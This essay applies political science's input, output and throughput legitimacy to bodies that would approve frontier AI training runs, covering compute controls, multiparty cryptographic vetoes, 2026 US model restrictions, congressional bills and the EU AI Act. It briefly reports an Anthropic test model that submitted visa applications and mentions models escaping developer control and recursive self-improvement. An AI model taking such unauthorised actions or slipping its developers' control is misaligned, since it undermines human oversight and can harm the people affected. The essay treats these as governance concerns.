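# Input, Output and Throughput Legitimacy as Standards for Bodies That Approve Frontier AI Training Runs

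## What are the three kinds of legitimacy, and what is a compute veto holder?

Legitimacy, in political science, is the right of a body to make decisions that bind other people. Parliaments, courts, central banks and food-safety agencies claim it on different grounds, which political scientists commonly sort into three kinds. A body has input legitimacy if the people it governs authorised it, usually by voting, and if it responds to what they want. It has output legitimacy if it solves their problems well. It has throughput legitimacy if the procedure between the vote and the result is good, with officials who hear the people concerned, give reasons and answer for what they do.

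AI companies make their most capable models in frontier training runs, which use very large numbers of specialised chips, often for months. Several proposals for governing AI would set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a run needs approval. A compute veto holder is the person or body that gives this approval, without which the run cannot legally or technically go ahead. The holder could be a government minister, whom voters can at least remove indirectly, or an insulated authority, a body whose members elected politicians cannot instruct or easily dismiss. An insulated authority is harder to justify, because the independence that makes it attractive also cuts it off from elections, the most familiar source of a right to decide.

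### From two standards to three

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, separated input from output in a 1970 book on the theory of democracy, and gave the distinction its best-known form in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Some of the vocabulary was older. In 1965, David Easton had described politics as a system in which citizens' demands and support go in and government decisions and actions come out, though he left what happens in between largely unexplained. Scharpf also drew on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people. He thought both input and output were necessary, and judged input, or government by the people, by how far citizens take part in the process that leads to laws, and output, or government for the people, by how well the laws solve problems.

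The European Union made the distinction between input and output legitimacy famous because it seemed to have a good deal of output legitimacy and not much input legitimacy. Schmidt (2010) points out in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* that Europeans elect a parliament but have no EU-level government they could vote out. Unelected bodies such as the European Central Bank, the Commission's competition authority and the Court of Justice hold much of the EU's power. Scharpf concluded that the EU had to base its legitimacy on output, since Europeans lacked the sense of being one people that input legitimacy would require.

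Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, argues that national regulators work in the "shadow of politics", meaning that the politicians who created them can change them or reverse their decisions if they care enough. EU bodies are much less exposed to this. For example, member states can overturn a Court of Justice ruling on the EU treaties only by amending the treaties unanimously. By the same reasoning, politicians could change or overrule a compute authority created by one country's statute much more easily than one that rests on a treaty among rival powers.

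Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what goes on inside the "black box" that Easton left unexamined. She thought scholars had written a great deal about particular EU procedures but had no general account of what good procedure contributes to the right to govern. To describe part of throughput, she added government "with the people" to Lincoln's phrase, meaning consultation of organised interests. She developed the idea in a 2013 article in *Political Studies*. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) lists five criteria for it (efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness) but denies that it can replace input or output legitimacy.

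Schmidt admits that the borders between the three kinds are not sharp. When a campaign group presses its members' concerns on officials from outside, that counts as input. When the officials bring the group into the drafting, that counts as throughput, and if they adopt its recommendation, one could even call the result output. For an authority that decides on training runs, though, the three are fairly easy to tell apart. Input legitimacy depends on whether voters ever agreed to have such a body, output legitimacy on whether it stops the dangerous runs and lets the safe ones through, and throughput legitimacy on whether it hears the applicant and the critics and publishes its reasons.

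### Having the right and seeming to have it

Each standard can be used to ask whether a body has the right to decide, which is normative legitimacy, or whether people believe it has that right, which is perceived legitimacy. Suppose that members of a licensing board secretly take money from an applicant. The board loses its right to decide with the first payment, but the public keeps trusting it until a newspaper prints the story. If a newspaper instead prints a false story about bribery, an honest board loses the public's trust but keeps its right to decide.

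Schmidt combines the two. Building on the sociologist Max Weber, she calls a government legitimate to the extent that citizens both accept it and find it acceptable, so that they comply voluntarily even when a decision goes against their interests. This definition is reasonable for a study of the EU, but it can obscure the case of the bribed board, which citizens accept but should not. Surveys and experiments on public opinion measure only perceived legitimacy, so they cannot settle whether the board took a bribe.

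### Why computing power can be controlled

A veto is worth little if people can get round it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of why a veto is harder to get round when it covers computing power, or compute, than when it covers the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can easily copy data, an algorithm or a finished model. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to deliver them. A large training run needs thousands of chips, usually in one building and using a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Engineers can also count the operations a run performs, so a regulator can base a rule on that number.

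Very few firms make AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ASML alone makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

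A veto holder could count on seeing the largest data centres, but not all of them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group that works from public sources, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for the largest sites, and a state with inspectors and an intelligence service would do better.

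A compute veto also weakens over time. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and better methods of splitting a run across several sites make it harder to detect. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models of any given year will probably still need more compute than any before them, as long as scaling up continues to improve models. Both can be true, so a veto over frontier runs can govern who first reaches a new level of ability, and when, but cannot by itself permanently prevent others from reaching it.

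### Proposals for who should hold the veto

Sastry and colleagues sketched the most direct form of the idea, which they call multiparty control. Several parties would share the "start switch" of a large run and cast digital "votes" or "vetoes" on it. The scheme would use multisignature cryptography, in which each party signs requests with a secret key and nobody else can forge its signature. The chips would begin a workload only when it carried all the required signatures. Within one country, the parties might be government regulators and independent auditors; an international body could also take part. As a precedent, they cite the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to open.

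They call the proposal speculative and think that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They also recognize the objection that matters most for legitimacy. Shared control spreads power in the sense that it stops a single company from imposing a risk on everyone else, but it also gives great power to each party with a veto. In the past, rules that gave many people a veto have blocked even the goals the rules were meant to serve. Secrecy is another problem, because the voters must know enough about a run to judge it, but the details are valuable to rivals and sometimes to hostile states.

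Belfield's proposal relies more on law than on technical locks. It starts with a duty to notify the government of a planned run, then adds a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe), and may end with regulators approving each run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Governments could enforce these rules by letting only compliant companies accumulate the chips.

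*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that could enforce rules on what the chip does. The power to set those rules might go to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". A companion study by Aarne and Petrie, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), compares ways of voting on the rules. If every approver must sign each change, no group can turn the rules against one member, but the approver least worried about risk then limits how strict the rules can get. If some number k of the n voters is enough, a majority can tighten the rules but can also use them against the minority. In the basic scheme, each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, so that everyone has to install the current one. A deadlocked vote would then shut the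 chips down, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules.

In Aarne and Petrie's analysis, the effect of a veto depends on what happens when the parties disagree. If several parties must approve each training run, disagreement stops the run. If they instead vote on changes to the rules, disagreement keeps the old rules in force, so a veto can protect runs that the other parties want to stop. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any approver halt AI development everywhere, reasoning that technology with such consequences should perhaps need the consent of all the major parties.

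*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, contains the most detailed approval procedure proposed. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The scheme insulates no one from the two governments. The technical body's director serves a four-year term, but the governments' council can recall the director at any time, and each government can veto the body's decisions. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the same draft but reduces it to a flat ban above the threshold, which leaves much less to judge.

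Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found approval in advance in four. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the cryptographic version, multiparty control, the lowest of four grades for feasibility and notes that nobody has built a prototype. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories, or what the chips should do when a signatory fails to respond. Some of these are engineering problems, but the choice of signatories is a problem of legitimacy.

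In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would give the decision to a politician. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported in September that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the most advanced development until the department had issued safety rules, and then require federal approval before companies deployed advanced systems. He thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. By November the Democrats had won the midterm elections, and Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the bill as gaining support. According to Wilkins, companies would need a permit even to work on advanced AI, and the head of the department would decide what counts as advanced.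 Presidents can dismiss cabinet secretaries at any time, so this veto holder would answer to an elected politician. None of these schemes is in force, although governments already have some powers to hold back a model.

### An invented authority

The three standards are easier to apply to a specific insulated body, so the example here is an invented authority. Its seven members are all experts and serve staggered eight-year terms. Politicians cannot instruct them and can dismiss them only for misconduct. Applicants' fees fund the authority, so a legislature cannot cut off its funding, but its income depends on the companies it judges. A training run above the threshold needs the votes of four members. The authority receives ten applications a year.

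That last figure is a guess, though a sensible one. Belfield expects regulators to concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies and thinks that a company able to carry out a frontier run does so once or twice a year, which gives five to twenty runs a year. With seven seats and eight-year terms, one seat can fall vacant in each of seven years and none in the eighth. If governments fill the seats as they come up, a government that lasts four years will fill three or four of them. Four members are enough to approve a run, so insulation slows political influence but doesn't prevent it.

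### One training run, from application to key

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, which Belfield describes as a standard trigger for closer scrutiny, and a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26. An H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves about 30% of that. On 100,000 such chips, the run would take 117 days. The site would draw about 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site, so the developer could hardly begin in secret.

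Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the developer's application would include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the number of operations. Belfield would add a safety case covering what abilities the developer expects the model to have, what could go wrong, how the developer will protect the model from theft, and which tests it will run during training. Nobody can examine the model before it exists, and the size of the run is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

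Next, the authority's staff test the evidence. They might read the code and data on the developer's premises, under supervision and with a log of who looked at what. Scher and colleagues propose this to protect trade secrets, and their draft makes insufficient access a ground for refusal. Outside assessors may comment. The staff can also agree in advance to let the developer make small changes during the run, since engineers seldom finish a run exactly as planned.

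The seven members then vote. Approval requires four yes votes, so an abstention or an empty seat has the same effect as a no. Blocking a run takes four members when all seats are filled and three when one is vacant.

The number of votes required determines whether the authority tends toward wrongful approvals, which allow dangerous runs, or wrongful refusals, which stop safe ones. If each member judges correctly nine times in ten and their errors are independent, the four-vote rule errs in about 0.3% of cases, whether the run is safe or dangerous. Requiring unanimous approval would let through only one dangerous run in ten million, but it would refuse 52% of safe ones, since all seven members judge correctly only 48% of the time. These figures are too optimistic for any real committee. Seven experts who read the same file, much of it written by the applicant, will often be wrong together,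 and no voting rule can correct a mistake they all share.

If four members approve, the authority releases its permission in one of two forms. The simpler is a legal document. Without it, the developer would break the law by starting the run, and a cloud company could cut off the chips. Ansari rates that kind of cut-off as possible today, though it would not work against developers who own their data centres. In the other form, the members sign with their keys, and the chips check for four valid signatures out of seven before they start. The permission could also include a limit. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small security blocks on each chip count down an allowance and halt the chip when it reaches zero. The authority could then release a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in four equal parts, each lasting about 29 days, and examine the partly trained model before releasing the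 next part.

The two forms differ most in the middle of a run, when staff see something that worries them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour. An authority that controls only a legal permit would also have to order a pause, which means finding the votes and trusting the developer to obey while the run continues. An authority that releases the allowance in parts only has to withhold the next part. The run then continues only if four members agree, so a divided authority stops it.

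## Who can already hold back a frontier model, and on what authority?

No law in the United States or the European Union makes a developer ask permission before starting a training run, so nobody there has the power the invented authority would have. But governments can hold back a model that already exists by limiting who may use it, and the US government did this several times in 2026. It relied mostly on directives, requests and warnings from the executive branch. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would put the power into law.

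### Deciding before the run or after it

The hypothetical authority would have to judge the run of 3 × 10^26 operations from the developer's forecast. A regulator of releases would know much more, because its staff could test the finished model. By then, however, the developer has paid for the training, the model can be stolen, and the developer's own employees may already be using it.

Use inside the company matters because AI now helps to build AI. After a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, people worried that AI companies were close to recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor without human help (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). A company could reach that point with a model it never released, and a power only to block releases would not stop it.

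A compute threshold does not automatically give anyone a say over training either. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would use a threshold to determine which developers it covers, but would place the check at release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, those developers would have to let the Department of Energy test their models before putting them on the market.

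State laws go less far. Those in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains, so they mainly give officials information rather than a veto. In November, California also released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies.

### The restrictions of June and July 2026

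The Trump administration was slow to consider holding models back. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), it spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI, and its main effort on the subject was trying to override state safety laws. Its attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

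On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a review of frontier models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the process. Federal agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build the framework, including a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide, after consulting other officials, which models were capable enough to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model could then give federal testers access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

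The order let developers choose whether to take part. It created no licence and no compulsory waiting period, and the law firm WilmerHale concluded that it gave the government no formal right to approve, reject or modify a model. Companies still had a commercial reason to do so, since they sell to federal agencies, defence contractors and banks, which would value the testing.

Less than two weeks later, around 12 June, the government issued a directive that the order had not provided for. It barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had unveiled only days before. Anthropic had presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos. The company took both models offline, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the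 result as an effective ban by the Commerce Department.

O'Brien cites no statute for the directive, and the executive order cannot have been its basis, because the order gave nobody a right to refuse anything. A ban that depends on nationality looks like export control, which the Commerce Department administers. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. If that was the basis, Anthropic had little prospect of an ordinary appeal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. The company could have applied for a licence, but only to the department that had just imposed the ban, and it negotiated instead.

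The negotiations produced two announcements on 26 June. OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. It did not name these customers, who numbered about 20. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could redeploy Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress".

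Fable stayed offline even though it was supposedly the safer model. This may have been justified, since Mythos went to a small group of defenders while Fable was a product for general users. O'Brien reports no published explanation that would have let outsiders check. The ban did not last, and by November Anthropic was offering the public a successor, Fable 5.2.

Two of the critics objected on different grounds. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees in Washington were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection concerns input and throughput legitimacy, and it would apply even if every decision had been correct. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and a former security chief at Facebook, thought the decision about Fable was wrong. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by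 Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also have. His objection concerns output legitimacy, and the law and process Trahan wanted would have answered it only if they had also led to a better decision.

The June restrictions had some input legitimacy. Voters elected Trump, and he can dismiss the officials who made these decisions, so the restrictions had a closer link to an election than the seven experts of the invented authority would have. But no act of Congress seems to have given anyone this particular power.

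The government's impartiality was also in doubt. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its Claude models, and Anthropic had sued the government. The government may have judged Mythos and Fable purely on their merits, but a fair procedure would normally keep that decision separate from the lawsuit.

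In July the arrangement seemed to become permanent. On 17 July, CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration now decided which companies got access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers had previously chosen their own partners, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, adds that the government made these access decisions through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

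A company that has just seen a competitor's models go offline may not feel free to decline, even if nobody orders it to take part. Calling the process voluntary also helps the government legally, because courts generally review only an agency's final decisions. If participation is officially the company's choice, there may be no decision to appeal.

The practice continued past the summer into December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills and treats a licence for every release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

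### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an under-secretary of defence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and did not discuss any new laws or rules.

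The force has nevertheless started giving instructions. Its leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or a failure to take responsibility, and Michael is building a system through which companies must report breaches, hacks and similar problems. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

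It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline. The force builds on an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September. He has called it "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding. The force's claim to authority therefore rests on the president's election and the companies' signatures, which show that the companies agreed but not that the public did. After what happened in June, a company may comply whatever the legal position.

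### The bills in Congress

Congress produced many AI bills in 2026 but passed none regulating frontier models. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). That ability is worth having, but requiring it does not settle who may order its use. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the bills then before the Senate had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

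The elections of 3 November improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily with them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read this as a mandate to address AI. It is at most a mandate to do something, since voters were not choosing between the schemes below. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone is present, so until January 2029 a bill will need either Trump's signature or a good many Republican votes.

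Hashim and colleagues consider three bills serious candidates. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

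The bills differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so delays at an overworked regulator would hold models back. Under SAFE, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would also get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, though most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts that it began as a bipartisan bill in July, seven weeks after a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The November revision made its rules a minimum that states may exceed and added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

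#### Who would test the models

SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that audit developers. Under the earlier bipartisan text, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would license these auditors, and developers would pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic's flotation in November valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, so a single penalty would be less than a millionth of its value.

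Supporters of private auditing think auditors would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules could. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. Verifiers might instead compete to please the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar plan from OpenAI, noted that with only about five frontier companies to assess, government testers might be faster and more independent. It also warned that the strength of a requirement to test every model depends on the agency having enough staff. The same limit applies to any body with a veto, including the invented authority with its ten applications a year.

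#### The nearest thing to a power over training

SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could demand specified levels of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Computing power is the most obvious input, so CAISI could presumably limit how much of it a developer used. That makes SAFE the closest of these three bills to a compute veto, although CAISI would set a limit in advance rather than judge each run. A developer that stayed within the limit could start as many runs as it liked. Such a limit requires fewer decisions and leaves less room for favouritism, but it cannot take account of what is unusual about a particular run. The permit in the Sanders and Casar bill goes further than SAFE.

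#### Who could remove the decision makers

All three bills would put the power in a department whose head the president can dismiss at will. Lutnick created CAISI, and a new Secretary could presumably reorganise it. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have established CAISI in statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary. An official who appoints someone can usually dismiss them too, unless a statute prevents it. Under this design, a president who wanted to favour one developer would have to replace at most two people, the Secretary and the director. None of these proposals would create an authority insulated from presidential control, and whether Congress could lawfully create one is a separate question.

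#### What the courts could do

In US law, a company can normally ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision as unlawful or arbitrary, unless Congress has excluded this. After the agency decides, the judges check whether it followed the law and had adequate reasons. Decisions under any of the three bills would be reviewable in this way unless the bill said otherwise. SAFE's sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

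Anthropic has proposed a very different arrangement. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

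To block the model, the department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

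Anthropic's draft is the only one of these proposals that gives the last word to someone politicians cannot easily dismiss, a federal judge with life tenure. The seven members of the invented authority would be insulated in the same sense, but the run stops if they are divided, whereas under the draft the model stays available unless the Commerce Department persuades the judge. The draft would therefore lead to more wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals than MONITOR would.

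Which error is worse depends on how dangerous the models are, but the draft has other weaknesses either way. Its evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, though he considers its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment good.

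The events of June help explain the draft. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid of rules aimed at itself than of a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not have taken Mythos and Fable offline without first convincing a judge, which would have answered Trahan's complaint about process. A company that had just been through this would also have reason to ask for more protection than the public needs. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

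### The European Commission and the companies themselves

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over release. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The run of 3 × 10^26 operations would pass the threshold on the fourth day, but the developer could continue it without the Commission's permission.

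The EU AI Act gives the European Commission power, from August 2026, to evaluate a frontier model and to ask its developer to reduce the model's risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. The Commission is therefore much better insulated from political pressure than the US Commerce Department, and its procedure is far more explicit. But it has no say over a model that its developer keeps out of Europe.

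Today, only the owners of a training run can straightforwardly stop it. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee reviews major releases and can delay them. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the committee could require measures up to halting a release. State officials had no part in choosing the committee's members, but they helped secure its powers, which gives it a weak connection to public authority.

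Anthropic's arrangements depend more on its managers. Under its 2024 scaling policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing share of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

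Bodies inside AI companies see the evidence first and can act before any government knows there is a problem. But they answer to a company that loses money when they say no, and a board may have to reverse its decision, as OpenAI's did after dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. Nobody outside the companies voted for these bodies, so they can claim legitimacy only from good results and the quality of their procedures, which outsiders mostly cannot inspect.

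### Who decides, what they can stop, and why anyone should accept it

| Who decides | What they can stop | What the power rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department and White House, since June 2026 | Release, or access by particular customers | Mandate, through an elected president; little visible procedure, and disputed results |
| Federal testers, under the June executive order | Nothing; they can test a model for up to 30 days if the developer agrees | Mandate, through the president's order |
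| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing by any known law; it demands incident reports and outside auditors | Mandate, through the president, and the companies' signatures |
| Commerce Department under MONITOR (bill) | Release of any advanced model it has not approved | Mandate from Congress, and procedure |
| Commerce Department under FRONTIER (revised bill) | Models it finds dangerous | Mandate from Congress, and procedure, through independent auditors |
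| Commerce Department under SAFE AI (draft) | Release, and growth in capabilities or inputs beyond set limits | Mandate from Congress, and results, through safety standards |
| A federal judge under Anthropic's draft | Release or use of a model that poses an imminent, very large risk | Procedure |
| European Commission | Availability in the EU | Procedure, with court review; an indirect mandate |
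| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Release of OpenAI's models | Procedure, partly under commitments to two states |
| Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Training and release of Anthropic's models | The company's own procedure; no public mandate |

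## Can an unelected authority be authorised by voters?

Voters choose very few of the people who govern them. They elect a legislature, the legislature passes a statute that creates an office, a minister or president appoints someone to it, and that person makes the decisions. Input legitimacy can pass down this chain, which is why an unelected judge or tax inspector can still act with the voters' authority. Voters must also be able to hold somebody responsible for decisions they dislike. In an ordinary government department, the official answers to a minister, and the minister can lose the next election.

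In 1789, when the first US Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the new departments, James Madison described a "chain of dependence" in which officers of every grade depend on the President, and the President on the community. Chief Justice John Roberts quotes him in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling that largely settles what form an American compute authority could take.

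An unbroken chain of delegation would connect voters to the invented authority, with its seven experts on staggered eight-year terms, but some links would be weak. Its statute would come from a legislature that voters had elected on many issues, of which AI was only one. If the statute only required members to approve "acceptably safe" runs, they would have to decide how much danger the public should bear, which no voter or legislator had settled. Appointment is also a weak link, because a new government would inherit all seven members and could replace them only as their terms ended.

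The authority is barely accountable to voters. Because politicians control neither its members nor its budget, voters who are angry about an approval can only elect a legislature that will change the statute. The American restrictions of June 2026 had the opposite problem, because they came under an elected president but apparently had no statutory basis.

### Why a legislature would tie its own hands

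Giandomenico Majone calls bodies like this non-majoritarian institutions, meaning that they perform public functions without answering directly to voters or their representatives. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone 1998) rejects expertise as a sufficient reason for having them, because politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts when they need advice. Majone finds two other explanations more plausible, that delegation saves legislators time and that it lets them avoid blame, but neither explains why European countries delegated little in the past and so much by the 1990s.

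Majone's own explanation is credible commitment, which means making a promise that people believe because it is hard to break. A legislature cannot bind the next one, and politicians who face regular elections gain little from policies whose benefits come later. His example is a water or electricity company, which cannot move its pipes and cables once it has paid for them. Politicians can then win votes by forcing prices below cost, and companies that expect this will not invest. Some economic historians argue that this is why nearly thirty American states took utility regulation away from their cities between 1907 and 1922.

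A developer with a new data centre is in a similar position, though less exposed, because it can sell the chips or use them to run existing models. The promise to the public to refuse dangerous runs matters more. A government might sincerely intend to keep it, then receive an application from the country's leading company a few months before an election, with a foreign rival close behind. The benefits of approval would come quickly, and any harm might come under a later government. Members of an unelected authority could keep the promise more easily because they do not need to win the election.

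Majone's argument also covers promises between countries. He notes that when states agree to fine polluters, each is tempted to go easy on its own firms, and the others cannot tell whether its regulators are using their discretion properly. EU countries therefore gave the European Commission powers that they could have kept under an ordinary agreement. Two countries that agreed to limit training runs would face the same problem, and each would find the other's promise easier to believe if the other's ministers could not order an approval.

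*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) uses a formal model to compare officials who face re-election with officials who do not. Re-election lets voters remove an official whose aims differ from theirs, but it also tempts officials to do what is popular even when they know it is wrong. Officials who do not face re-election do better when voters know little about the right decision and are slow to learn its results. Both conditions hold for training runs. The drawback is that voters cannot remove a bad appointee, who could serve for eight years at the invented authority.

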